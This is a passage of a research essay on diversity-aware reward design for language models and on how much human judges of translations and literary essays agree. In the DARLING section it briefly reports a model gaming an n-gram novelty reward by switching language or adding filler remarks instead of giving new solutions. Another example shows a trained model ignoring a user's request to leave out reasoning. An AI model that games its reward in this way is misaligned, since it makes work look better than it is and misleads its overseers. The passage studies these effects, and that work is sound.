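| Single answers | Three separate answers | 0.62 | 50 | 1,191 |
| Single answers | List of three | 0.67 | 42 | 695 |
| Lists of three | List of three | 0.79 | 42 | 677 |

Training on lists worked better than asking an ordinary model for a list. But the first diagnosis in the trained model's list was correct less often than the ordinary model's single answer, which matters to a user who will read only one. On programming tasks, however, the accuracy of one answer rose from 29% to 49%.

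The programming test also shows that counting different answers can easily mislead. Puri and colleagues counted two programs as different if their syntax trees, which represent the structure of the code, differed. In one of their examples, the task is to check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. The first and third programs on the model's list both turn the numbers into text and compare the lengths, and the only real difference is that they store intermediate results at different steps. Only the second program, which repeatedly divides by ten, takes another approach.

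The larger obstacle for creative work is specifying the set *Y*\*. The medical dataset lists plausible diagnoses for each case, and tests can check a program. Nobody has a list of all the good stories for a prompt, and Dreyer and Marcu couldn't even list all the translations of a news sentence. An LLM judge could classify stories as inside or outside the set, but its mistakes would affect the reward. Someone would also have to decide when two stories count as different.

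### Rewarding difference along with quality

Li and colleagues' method, DARLING, needs no list of valid answers. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores the quality of each. A second program, trained on human judgments, identifies responses that mean essentially the same thing. Each response's reward is its quality score multiplied by the share of the other responses that differ from it in meaning.

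In one example, a model writes four jokes about programming, two of which rely on the double meaning of "bug". The method multiplies each joke's quality score by the fraction of the other jokes it differs from. Each "bug" joke differs from two of the other three, so it keeps two-thirds of its quality score, while the remaining jokes keep all of theirs. An original but terrible joke still gets a very low reward, because its quality score is low to begin with.

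With this penalty, a small difference in quality makes the lower-scoring response slightly less common instead of eliminating it. Suppose the model writes only two stories, one about a burglar that scores 0.80 and one about the retired teacher that scores 0.78. If it writes the burglar story with probability *p*, then on average a share 1 − *p* of the other responses will differ from that story, so its reward is 0.80(1 − *p*). The teacher story's reward is 0.78*p*. The two rewards are equal when *p* is about 0.51, and if either story becomes more common than that, its reward falls below the other's. The teacher story therefore settles at about 49% of responses, roughly one percentage point below an even split. Without the penalty, the 0.02 gap would eventually eliminate it.

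The table shows how Llama 3.1 8B performed with different rewards. The last column is its win rate on creative-writing prompts, judged by GPT-4o.

| Reward | Distinct responses | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.28 | 7.1 |
| Quality alone | 2.08 | 61.1 |
| Quality × share of unusual word sequences | 3.59 | 71.9 |
| Quality × share of responses that differ (DARLING) | 5.49 | 68.8 |

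Li and colleagues rewarded the model more for four-word sequences that appeared in no other response, as a less compute-intensive substitute for judging meaning. This reward is easy to exploit. In mathematics, the model learned to write in another language or add remarks about how hard the problem was, which produced unusual word sequences without a new solution.

DARLING's own result is probably somewhat inflated. The program that judged differences between responses during training learned from the same human annotations as the program used to test for distinct responses. This risks the metric interference that Pombal and colleagues described. Part of the gain also came from Li and colleagues' decision to stop rescaling the rewards for each prompt. With the usual rescaling, DARLING reached only 3.35 distinct responses. Language models judged all the writing, so it is unclear whether people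 would prefer it.

The method also suits stories better than translations. Good translations of a sentence mostly share its meaning, so a program that compares meanings would group "Are you tired?" with "You tired?" and would not help preserve either wording. Worse, a mistranslation would get a bonus for its different meaning, and only the quality score could cancel it.

In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to training directly on pairs of preferred and rejected stories. They measured how much each story differed from others for the same prompt, and used this to help the model learn more from good stories that were also rare. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range*, the resulting texts were 23% more varied, while their quality,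 as scored by a reward model based on Reddit, fell by 5%. Given the prompt "Why are you shaking, my love? You're king now", GPT-4o mostly wrote about nervous new rulers, while Chung and colleagues' much smaller model wrote about bear princes and supernatural events under water.

Another approach scores the variety of a whole group of responses at once. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* uses the determinant of a table of similarities between them. For two responses with similarity *s*, a simple version is

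$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1&s\\s&1\end{pmatrix}=1-s^2,$$

which is 1 for unrelated responses, 0.36 when *s* is 0.8, and 0 for identical ones. In a larger group, a single pair of identical responses makes the whole determinant zero.

Some methods correct for rarity without comparing responses. In GX-Chen and colleagues' method, MARA, a good but rare output earns extra reward, and the amount is derived from the formula for the best model. If two equally good outputs start with probabilities of 90% and 10% and β is 0.1, the rarer one needs an extra 0.1 × ln 9, or 0.22, for the two to become equally likely. They report more variety with no loss of quality. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead divides each output's reward by its probability, which leads the model to produce outputs in proportion to their rewards. Bad outputs must then earn almost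 no reward, because there are so many more of them. A bonus for rarity could also reward a good story for containing an odd typo, if the typo doesn't lower the quality score.

A bonus can only help with outputs the model sometimes produces. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) therefore trains the model on varied creative writing before using reinforcement learning.

All these methods protect only the kinds of variety they measure. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examined two story features that common measures miss, the emotional arc and the type of opening. Both became less varied even in models whose training was meant to preserve variety. Twenty stories could therefore differ in characters, settings and vocabulary but all begin with the weather and end in reconciliation.

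### One reader, one answer

Someone who asks for a translation usually wants one good version and may not care what other people received. An example from Li and colleagues gives this objection some support. A user who wants to buy a leather wallet asks for a single shop to try first, without the reasoning. The original model answered "Amazon" all four times. After training with DARLING, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, and gave reasons every time, although the user had asked it not to. If one shop were clearly best, the variety would also be a disadvantage.

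Uniform outputs mostly harm readers as a group. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a 2024 experiment in which AI help improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. Each writer could be satisfied with the result while the collection became duller. Variety also helps a single user who wants to choose among several drafts, but it is a fault within one long translation, as in Kim and colleagues' mixed documents. A developer therefore has to decide where variety is useful before rewarding it.

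### Whose judgment counts

Varied outputs may still all suit the same group of readers. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon and colleagues (2022) dealt with disagreement between groups over whether online comments are toxic. They trained a model to predict how each individual annotator would rate a comment. A developer then decides the makeup of a jury, such as how many members should come from each social group. The system draws annotators who fit, predicts their ratings and combines those ratings into a verdict. When practitioners chose their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed.

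A prose jury with equal numbers from the ornate and plain camps would split evenly between the two versions. The gap of 0.32 would disappear, and training would not change the starting balance. A jury that matched the population, with 60% from the ornate camp, would restore the gap. Choosing a jury makes the weight given to each camp explicit, but each output still gets a single score, so the method doesn't by itself reward a range of outputs.

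Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three things that a developer might want from a model that serves many people:

- Overton pluralism means that one response presents the range of reasonable answers, such as several readings of a poem.
- Steerable pluralism means that the model can adopt a particular perspective or style when a user asks for it.
- Distributional pluralism means that the model's answers, taken together, occur in the same proportions as in a chosen population.

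These goals call for different rewards. Puri and colleagues' lists come close to meeting the first goal. For the second, the reward model's scores have to depend on the reader, so that ornate prose scores higher for one reader than for another. DARLING doesn't achieve the third, because it pushes two equally good styles towards equal shares even if 60% of the population prefers one of them.

Somebody also has to decide which answers are reasonable, or which population the model should match. Qualified judges are the obvious choice for a translation or an interpretation of a poem. They need to agree fairly well on which outputs are valid, but not on which valid output is best.

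## How far qualified judges agree

If one translator scores a translation 85 and another scores it 65, one of them may have missed an error, the instructions may have been vague, or the two translators may want different things from a translation. Developers usually average such scores, which is sensible if the gap is noise. But if the translators applied different but reasonable standards, the gap is evidence that the task allows more than one kind of good work.

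### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. It can be high by luck. Two judges who each accept 91% of translations at random will agree on about 84% of them. A chance-corrected measure therefore compares the observed agreement *p<sub>o</sub>* with the agreement *p<sub>e</sub>* that chance would produce:

$$\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

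The result is 0 when judges agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The measures differ in how they estimate *p<sub>e</sub>*. Kappa uses the rate at which each judge gives each verdict, so if both judges accept a share π of the items, *p<sub>e</sub>* is π² + (1 − π)². AC1, proposed by Kilem Gwet, uses 2π(1 − π) when there are two verdicts, which is small when nearly every item gets the same verdict.

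The table shows two invented sets of 100 translations, each with 12 disagreements split evenly between the judges.

| | Mostly good translations | Half good, half bad |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges accept | 85 | 44 |
| Both judges reject | 3 | 44 |
| Only one judge accepts | 12 | 12 |
| Raw agreement | 88% | 88% |
| Kappa | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| AC1 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

Of the 15 translations in the first set that at least one judge rejected, both judges rejected only 3. Kappa is low because the judges mostly disagree about which translations are bad, and AC1 is high because few translations are bad. Kappa for the HealthBench physicians works out to about 0.36.

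For scores on a scale, researchers often report the mean absolute difference, which is the average gap between two judges' scores for the same item. Suppose Anna gives three translations 80, 60 and 90, and Ben gives them 70, 50 and 80. Their scores differ by 10 points on average, but they rank the translations identically because Ben is just stricter. Carla gives them 90, 60 and 80. Her scores differ from Anna's by only 6.7 points on average, but she prefers the first translation and Anna prefers the third. This disagreement matters more for training than Ben's strictness does, because it changes which translation ranks first.

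### Experts, crowds and second opinions

Some disagreement comes from differences in skill. *Experts, Errors, and Context* had professional translators use MQM to mark errors in the output of leading WMT 2020 systems for English to German and Chinese to English. Their ranking of the systems differed substantially from WMT's ranking, which came from crowd workers. The professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine translations, and some automatic metrics agreed with them better than the crowd did. The professionals also used a more demanding method, so expertise may not explain the whole difference. Still, averaging many crowd ratings would not have produced the professionals' ranking, because the crowd workers shared some of their errors.

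Professionals disagree with each other too. In the 2025 round of WMT, most translations received two separate ESA judgments. Lavie and colleagues treated the first judge's error marks as correct and scored the second judge as if that judge were a metric. They used F1, which combines two shares: how much of the second judge's marked text the first had also marked, and how much of the first judge's marked text the second had also marked. Marks that overlapped but differed in severity earned half credit. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) also reports how closely the judges' overall scores correlated on a set of translations that every judge for a language pair had rated.

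| Translation | Second judge's F1 for error marks (%) | Best automatic system's F1 (%) | Correlation of judges' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Maasai | 93 | 35 | 0.17 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78 | 21 | 0.96 |
| English to Serbian | 60 | 23 | 0.57 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 57 | 9 | 0.85 |
| English to Icelandic | 38 | 29 | 0.69 |
| English to Ukrainian | 37 | 9 | 0.64 |
| English to Estonian | 33 | 17 | 0.53 |
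| English to Italian | 31 | 12 | 0.51 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 28 | 12 | 0.35 |
| English to Russian | 26 | 12 | 0.36 |
| English to Chinese | 12 | 9 | 0.23 |
| English to Japanese | 12 | 10 | 0.28 |

The second judge also scored 35% for Czech to German and 18% for English to Czech, but the records list only one annotator for each pair, so the figures may not describe two different people.

Judges agreed most closely on errors in Maasai, but their scores correlated least there. The translations were so bad that judges often marked whole segments as wrong, so their marks overlapped almost completely. Even the best system averaged under 10 points out of 100. With nearly all the scores close to zero, small differences between them were mostly chance, and the correlation was low for the same reason that kappa was low in the invented set of mostly good translations. Scores for Egyptian Arabic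 varied much more. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the requested dialect and scored close to zero, while a few others scored well, and two judges can easily agree about a difference that large.

Agreement was weakest for Chinese and Japanese, where most of the systems were good and judges marked only one or two errors per segment. The low figures don't prove that taste mattered most here, although one would expect it to under these conditions. When errors are rare, two judges who highlight slightly different words lose much of their overlap. When Lavie and colleagues averaged F1 scores computed for each segment, the second judge's figure for Japanese rose from 12% to 64%, presumably because judges got full credit for segments in which neither found an error. So the two judges often agreed that a paragraph had no errors, but seldom agreed on the errors in the others.

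The kind and number of judges also varied by language pair, from professional translators to high-performing crowd workers, and from 2 judges for Ukrainian to 40 for Japanese. The table is therefore a poor guide to which languages are inherently harder to judge.

### Whether metrics have caught up with people

When human judges agree little with each other, a metric may not need to be very good to match them. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) tested this in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* by adding human judges to the usual comparison of metrics. The best metrics often ranked level with the human judges or above them. But the researchers warn against concluding that metrics have reached human parity, and question whether current tests can still measure progress.

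A metric that outperforms a single human judge may still be less accurate than a panel of judges. For example, if translations vary in quality with a variance of 1, and each judge adds independent error with a variance of 1, two judges' scores will correlate at 0.50. A metric with half as much error variance will correlate with a judge at 0.58, but the average of four judges will correlate with a fifth at 0.63.

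The WMT25 results depend heavily on the measure. For Japanese, the best automatic grader was only 2 points behind the second judge when Lavie and colleagues pooled all the error marks, but 19 points behind when they averaged over segments. In a test of finding disastrous translations, meaning those the first judge scored below 10, the second judge reached 98% for Egyptian Arabic, against 84% for the best automatic grader. The second judge also led for Serbian and Bhojpuri, where many outputs were in the wrong script or language. But the best automatic grader led by 54% to 46% for Icelandic and by 16% to 13% for Russian. The 13% shows that the two Russian judges rarely agreed on which translations were disasters, so an automatic grader can hardly do well by that standard either.

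### How much one judge disagrees with themselves

Having a judge rate the same translation twice can show how much of the disagreement is momentary noise. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Contrastive ESA* while testing cESA, a new version of ESA. In cESA, judges choose scores in steps of 5, with a description of what each range means. A tutorial shows them how to mark errors, and they can see several translations of the same text side by side.

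Professional translators rated translations from English into Japanese in two experiments. The first compared ordinary ESA with cESA, showing one translation at a time. The second used cESA throughout and varied the number of translations on the screen from one to four. It covered 97 segments from news, videos and social media, each with ten translations, one of them by a human. Two sets of judges rated everything, and individual judges saw some translations twice. The stability column gives the average rank correlation between the systems' order on part of the data and their order on all of it.

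| Method | Seconds per segment | Difference between two judges | Difference between one judge's two ratings | Stability of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First experiment* | | | | |
| ESA | 151.0 | 15.9 | 5.9 | 0.964 |
| cESA, one translation | 167.3 | 13.4 | 5.5 | 0.962 |
| *Second experiment* | | | | |
| cESA, one translation | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 0.802 |
| cESA, two translations | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 0.786 |
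| cESA, three translations | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 0.813 |
| cESA, four translations | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 0.797 |

The experiments used different judges and systems, so only rows from the same experiment are comparable. In the first, clearer instructions reduced the difference between judges by about a sixth, though rating took slightly longer. In the second, showing three translations together instead of one took 31% less time and reduced the difference between judges from 20.0 to 17.0 points, but it did not make individual judges more consistent with themselves. Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three, which was about as many as the judges said they could handle.

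Showing judges the translations side by side biased their scores only slightly. A translation scored about half a point lower on average when shown with stronger ones, and its position on the screen made very little difference.

The improvement in agreement may be smaller than it looks, because judges who use a narrower range of scores will differ by fewer points even if they agree no better about which translation deserves a higher score. With one translation per screen, the scores of different translations differed by 22.2 points on average, hardly more than two judges' scores for the same translation did. With three per screen, the average difference between translations fell to 17.8 points for those on separate screens and 12.9 for those on the same screen. The ranking's stability rose by only 0.011, which suggests that most of the benefit was the time saved.

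The gap between the third and fourth columns does show that momentary carelessness can't explain all the disagreement. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the share of the variance between judges that comes from lasting differences is roughly

$$1-\left(\frac{d_{\text{same}}}{d_{\text{two}}}\right)^2,$$

where *d*<sub>same</sub> is the average difference between one judge's two ratings and *d*<sub>two</sub> the average difference between two judges. This gives 86% for ordinary ESA and 76% for cESA with one translation, though only 45% with two translations. The estimates vary so much partly because few translations appeared twice.

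A lasting difference between judges may not be a matter of taste. It could also come from strictness like Ben's, from different readings of the instructions, or from a judge not knowing a technical term and so missing the same mistake both times. The within-judge figures may also understate the noise. Judges saw all the translations of a document on successive screens and could go back to earlier ones, so some may have recognized a repeated translation and copied their first score.

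### Why averages can still rank systems

Two judges may differ by 20 points on a single translation, but random errors shrink over a large test, as they do with flawed answer keys. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, use the standard formula for the variance of an average difference between two systems,

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y_1-Y_2)}{n},$$

where *Y*<sub>1</sub> and *Y*<sub>2</sub> are the two systems' human scores on the same segment and *n* is the number of segments. If the difference on one segment has a standard deviation of 24 points, the average over 64 segments has a standard error of 3 points, and the average over 576 segments has a standard error of 1. A real difference of 3 points between the systems would be invisible in the first test and fairly clear in the second.

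Testing both systems on the same segments also helps, because a hard segment then lowers both scores. In six sets of WMT data, Gao and colleagues found that using different segments for each system increased the variance by 16% to 181%. Having the same judge rate both systems likewise cancels out that judge's strictness.

Gao and colleagues don't model disagreement between judges, and a judge's lasting preference, like the habits of an answer key's author, does not average out over segments. Suppose that judges differ in how much they favour one system's style over the other's, with a standard deviation of τ. With *m* judges, the variance becomes

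$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y_1-Y_2)}{n}+\frac{\tau^2}{m},$$

if the first term now covers only the variation from segment to segment. If τ is 6 points and there are two judges, the standard error stays above 4.2 points even after a million segments. Only more judges can reduce it, and if they all come from the same school of translation, the average will be a very precise estimate of that school's taste.

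Averages identified the weak systems reliably, but the order near the top depended on who judged, what they read and how they read it. In Zouhar and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a system called Algharb took the top two places and two other systems always came last, however many translations the judges saw at once. The human translation was fifth when judges saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three or four. It came first in WMT25's official evaluation, which used other judges and included literary texts.

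Automatic graders can produce averages that are precise but wrong. Gao and colleagues computed 95% confidence intervals for the difference between two systems from scores given by GEMBA, an LLM judge. The intervals were very narrow, but only about 30% of them contained the difference that human judges had found. When Gao and colleagues corrected GEMBA's scores with a small number of human ratings, about 95% of the intervals contained that difference, and they were still narrower than intervals computed from the human ratings alone.

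### What the judges weigh

Two judges who notice the same things can still give different scores if one cares more about accuracy and the other about natural language, which translation researchers call adequacy and fluency. MQM combines the two by adding up the points for both kinds of error, but this doesn't give them equal influence over a ranking. Suppose three systems lose 2, 6 and 10 points for errors of meaning, and 3, 2 and 1 points for awkward language. The totals are 5, 8 and 11, so a metric that detects only errors of meaning would produce the same ranking as MQM, while one that detects only awkward language would reverse it.

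Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, measure this balance as

$$\beta=\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_f^2},$$

where σ<sub>a</sub>² and σ<sub>f</sub>² are the variances of the systems' adequacy and fluency scores. In the example with three systems, β is 0.94. Its value depends on which systems happen to take part in a test, and it varies a good deal between years and language pairs. Shayegh and Kazemi change it by giving some systems more weight in the comparison and others less, while keeping the weights as equal as possible.

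To check that this worked, Shayegh and Kazemi took real metrics and shifted their scores by known amounts towards adequacy or fluency. In all 11 datasets, the test increasingly favoured the versions shifted towards adequacy as β rose. They then compared versions of MetricX and xCOMET. On Chinese-to-English data from 2023, the metrics repeatedly swapped ranks as the balance between adequacy and fluency changed. On English-to-German data from 2024, the order stayed largely the same. They chose these two cases to show the contrast, so the cases don't indicate how often the order changes. The changes in weight were tiny, equivalent to losing at most one system out of 15 or 16, which makes the instability on the Chinese-to-English data more striking.

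The balance also isn't the main reason such rankings are unstable. Shayegh and Kazemi found that randomly removing systems changes the ranking of metrics even when β stays fixed.

They advise writing a few pairs of translations, with one version slightly more accurate and the other slightly more natural, deciding which is better for the purpose, and then setting β so that the test favours metrics that rank the pairs the same way. A legal publisher and a publisher of novels could reasonably choose different values of β and end up with different reward models.

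Rankings can also change when judges are allowed to reward good writing, as a small study of Serbian shows. A machine translation researcher re-examined nine translations of 40 documents from WMT25, marking exceptionally idiomatic passages as well as those with errors. The system GemTrans had officially ranked eighth or ninth, but 5.7% of its words were in idiomatic passages, more than in the human translation. Subtracting the words in errors and adding those in idiomatic passages placed GemTrans alongside GPT-4.1, which had officially ranked second or third. Only one person marked the passages, and nobody has tested whether other judges would choose the same ones.

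### Disagreement that more judges don't remove

If disagreement were only noise, more ratings would make each item's true answer clearer. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task that sounds much less subjective than translation. For example, some people will say that "A man is holding a guitar" probably implies that the man is a musician, while others will say that he could be holding it for another reason, such as moving house.

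Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, collected 50 ratings for each of about 500 sentence pairs. For roughly a fifth of the pairs, the ratings fitted two separate groups of opinion better than one group spread around an average. The disagreements often persisted as they added ratings and when they gave people more context.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 labels for each of the 4,645 examples in their dataset, ChaosNLI, and people still disagreed on many of them. The language models of the time were nearly perfect on the examples where people agreed, but hardly beat guessing on those where people disagreed most. Many of the examples came from earlier datasets, where only three of five people had agreed on the label, so ChaosNLI shows that disagreement can persist with more labels but doesn't measure how common it is.

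*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang et al., 2024) found that standard reward models didn't distinguish pairs of responses that divided their judges from pairs on which everyone agreed. In theory, a Bradley–Terry model should give almost equal scores to two responses that split their judges evenly. Part of the reason it doesn't may be that developers often keep only the majority's choice for each pair, which leaves no record of the disagreement in the training data. The paper traced disagreements to vague requests, differences in style, refusals and annotators' errors, and found that errors didn't cause most of them. LLM judges also usually picked a clear winner where people were divided.

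The same problem affects the tests that developers use to choose an LLM judge. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan et al., 2025) studies cases in which a rater finds more than one rating reasonable but has to pick one. Suppose that people and an LLM judge all think "You tired?" could fairly count as neutral or informal. If the people usually pick "neutral" and the LLM judge usually picks "informal", the test will record a disagreement, although they hold the same view. Another LLM judge might score better because it picks the same rating as people in these cases, even if it makes more mistakes on the clear ones.

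Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters for every rating they consider reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and nine language models, judges chosen by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with these fuller ratings. Collecting the fuller ratings requires more work from each rater, but it directly measures which verdicts competent people would accept, and a reward model for tasks with several correct outputs needs that information.

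### Telling the causes apart

Carelessness, unclear guidelines and real plurality should respond differently to a few simple tests.

| Test | Carelessness | Unclear guidelines | Real plurality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge rates the same work again after a few weeks | The rating often changes | The rating may stay the same | The rating mostly stays the same |
| Judges get a clearer rule or missing context | Little changes | The differences shrink | The differences remain |
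| Judges see the errors that others marked | They accept errors they had missed | They argue about whether the rule applies | They see the same features and still prefer different versions |
| Judges list every verdict they find reasonable | The lists may still conflict | The lists depend on how each judge reads the rule | The lists overlap |

Unclear guidelines probably caused some of the disagreement in the WMT25 judgments of Serbian. The task asked for Cyrillic script, but some systems wrote in the Latin alphabet, which Serbian readers also use. Judges marked every word of some of these translations as an error, yet gave them scores ranging from 10 to 90. A rule that fixed the penalty for the wrong script would probably have removed most of that spread. The organizers could not have worked out what the penalty should be by averaging more scores.

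Researchers should remove differences in strictness before looking for differences in taste, for instance by subtracting each judge's average score. They can then check whether a judge's preferences in one half of the texts predict that judge's preferences in the other half better than the other judges' preferences do. If so, the judge has a consistent standard. That standard can still be mistaken, so the judges also need to see each other's reasons.

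Asking readers to repeat a comparison can also distinguish the two populations that each chose ornate prose 58% of the time, one with a mild shared preference and the other split into opposing camps. Readers in the first population will give the same answer both times in 51% of cases, compared with 82% in the second. A developer could detect a difference that large by having 100 readers repeat a single comparison once they have had time to forget their first answer.

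## Grading literary interpretations that contradict each other

Two interpretations of a story can both deserve full marks even if they contradict each other. In some other tasks, several outputs can be right because they mean nearly the same thing, as "Are you tired?" and "You tired?" do.

The standard example is Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw* (1898). A governess takes charge of two children and comes to believe that two dead servants are haunting them. Early reviewers read it as a ghost story. In 1934 the critic Edmund Wilson argued that she imagines the ghosts, and critics have disagreed ever since. The governess narrates nearly all of the story herself, so both sides can explain the same events.

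| What happens | If the ghosts are real | If she imagines them |
|---|---|---|
| She describes a strange man, and the housekeeper, Mrs Grose, recognizes the dead Quint | She knows his face because she has seen him | She had heard about him, or Mrs Grose jumped to a conclusion |
| Mrs Grose stands beside her at the lake and can't see Miss Jessel | Only some people can see the ghosts | Nobody is there |
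| Miles cries "Peter Quint—you devil!" and dies | He is finally naming the ghost | He is guessing whom she means, and the devil is the governess |

A third group of critics thinks that James deliberately left the question open.

### Whether one reading must be correct

In *Validity in Interpretation* (1967), the critic E. D. Hirsch argued that a text means what its author meant by it. He held that this meaning doesn't change, though the text's significance, or how its meaning relates to a reader's own concerns, can differ for each reader. Philosophers use the term "critical monism" for the view that each work has a single correct interpretation.

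Hirsch thought critics should work out which reading is more probable, though he didn't expect certainty, and look outside the text when both readings fit it. One of his examples is Wordsworth's "A slumber did my spirit seal", an eight-line poem about a dead woman. Cleanth Brooks found horror at her lifelessness in it, while F. W. Bateson found comfort in her becoming part of nature. Hirsch thought both readings were coherent, since each critic made the details fit his idea of the whole. He preferred Bateson's because it was closer to what Wordsworth believed at the time.

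The same kind of evidence mildly favours the reading that the ghosts in *The Turn of the Screw* are real. James wrote in his notebook in 1895 that the Archbishop of Canterbury had told him a story about wicked dead servants who haunt children, and in a 1908 preface he compared Quint and Miss Jessel to goblins and demons. But he also described the story in that preface as a trap for readers who are hard to fool, so he may not have been entirely straightforward there.

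A grader that followed Hirsch would have a tentative answer key. Suppose experts put the probability that the ghosts in *The Turn of the Screw* are real at 70%. If an essay's reward is the probability that its reading is correct, a model will learn to argue for real ghosts every time. Rewarding the model for stating the right level of confidence would be fairer, but nobody can check the 70% estimate with James.

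Stanley Fish denied that the text could settle such disputes. In *Is There a Text in This Class?* (1980), he argued that readers belong to interpretive communities, whose shared ways of reading determine what they see as evidence. In one of his examples, Kathleen Raine took the "forests of the night" in Blake's "The Tyger" as a sign that the tiger is evil, while Hirsch pictured tall, straight trees and took the forests as a sign of order.

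Fish agreed that critics rule out some readings. They would reject a reading of William Faulkner's "A Rose for Emily" as a story about Eskimos, he said, but only because no community currently reads in a way that would produce it. If someone found a letter in which Faulkner said he believed he was an Eskimo changeling, critics would soon find Eskimo meanings in the story. Developers therefore have to say whose standards a grader applies and update the grader as those standards change. A reward model trained on the judgments of critics from 1900 would probably have given Wilson's essay a failing grade.

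The philosopher Michael Krausz defended a middle position in *Rightness and Reasons* (1993). He argued that some works have several admissible but opposing interpretations, and that critics should call these reasonable or apt rather than true. A critic can then prefer one reading, and give reasons for it, without ruling out the other. This is a form of critical pluralism, the view that a work can have several acceptable interpretations that don't combine into one. A grader based on Krausz's position would accept both readings of the governess without ranking them.

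Robert Stecker, another philosopher, argued in the 1990s that monism and pluralism are compatible because critics have different aims. If the question is what James was doing when he wrote the story, all the true answers can be combined into one account, which may be that he left the matter open. Incompatible answers can all be acceptable when the question is how to get the most out of the story, because they don't have to be true. Stecker's argument is the most useful of the four for developers because it suggests an easy improvement, which is to state in the prompt whether the answer should give James's intention or a rewarding way to read the story.

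*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how the American judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to test the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", and points out that this implicitly assumes there is one correct answer. A developer who asks an LLM judge which reading of James is right makes the same assumption.

Even someone who accepts several readings of a poem has to reject some. For *Practical Criticism* (1929), I. A. Richards gave thirteen poems without their authors' names to audiences at Cambridge, mostly students of English, and collected their written comments. They disagreed widely about what the poems meant and which were good. Richards blamed much of this on bad reading. He listed ten difficulties, starting with failure to make out a poem's plain sense and including stock responses and irrelevant personal memories. A wide spread of readings is therefore weak evidence that a poem has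 many valid ones. However, Richards himself decided which readings were mistakes, so his book doesn't measure how often independent experts would have agreed with him.

### Marking the argument instead of the conclusion

Teachers grade literature essays without first settling which interpretation is correct. The Advanced Placement (AP) English Literature exam, which American high-school students can take for college credit, includes three essays. The College Board's *AP English Literature and Composition 2025 Scoring Guidelines* (2025) give each essay up to six points.

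| Part of the score | Points | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Thesis | 1 | A defensible interpretation |
| Evidence and commentary | 4 | Specific evidence for every claim, with consistent explanations of how it supports the argument |
| Sophistication | 1 | For example, exploring tensions in the work or accounting for other interpretations |

On two of the three questions, a student can earn all four points for evidence only by also explaining how several literary techniques contribute to the meaning.

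A thesis is defensible if the work contains at least minimal evidence for it, even if the student never cites that evidence. "The governess sees real ghosts" and "The governess imagines the ghosts" would both qualify. "The governess looks after two children" wouldn't, because it needs no defense. A student can earn the sophistication point by dealing seriously with the rival reading, but just noting that another reader might disagree is not enough.

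Like the rubrics used as rewards, this scheme lets the writer choose the conclusion. But four of the six points still depend on a marker's judgment of how well the evidence supports the argument, and a marker who is sure that the ghosts are real may find the evidence for the opposite reading weak.

Engelhard and Myford (2003), in *Monitoring Faculty Consultant Performance in the Advanced Placement English Literature and Composition*, analysed the 1999 AP English Literature exam and estimated that correcting for strict and lenient markers would have changed about 30% of students' grades, almost all by one grade or less. For AP exams in general, *Reliability of Advanced Placement Examinations* reports that inconsistent marking is a much greater problem than consistent strictness, and that variation from question to question matters more than inconsistent marking.

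The 1999 markers gave each essay a single overall score on a longer scale, so the 30% may not apply to the six-point scheme. Markers are probably still under time pressure, though. Price (2024) reports 389,272 students and 1,815 markers in *Chief Reader Report on Student Responses*. With three essays per student, that is an average of more than 640 essays per marker, even if each essay has only one marker.

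England's exam regulator, Ofqual, has compared literature with other subjects. Exam boards there secretly mix answers that senior examiners have already marked into other examiners' marking, and treat the senior examiners' mark as definitive. In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira used these answers to estimate a candidate's probability of getting the definitive grade. It ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature, but was above 0.95 in every qualification if the next grade up or down also counted. In an earlier Ofqual study, the averages were just over 50% for English literature, about 85% for physics and about 95% for French, according to the Tes article *Markers disagree with ‘correct’ grades on half of English literature exam papers*.

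The definitive mark also serves as an answer key. Rhead and colleagues acknowledge that an answer may deserve more than one legitimate mark, in which case the chance of getting a legitimate mark would be somewhat higher than their figures. They add that the definitive mark may be wrong if most examiners choose a different one.

In a second Ofqual project, teams of up to eight examiners each marked the same 100 exam scripts. The principal examiner for each paper then rated the others by comparing a sample of their marks with his or her own. *Marking consistency studies* (Holmes, Morin and colleagues) left out the examiners with the lowest rating. Not counting the principals, this removed 14 of the 51 examiners in English literature and none of the 21 in mathematics. Some of the 14 may have been careless, but others may have applied a reasonable standard that the principal examiner didn't share.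 In that case, leaving them out made English literature marking look more consistent than it is.

None of these figures show whether markers penalize readings they disagree with. Two markers who both think the ghosts are real could still disagree about how well a student has argued for that reading.

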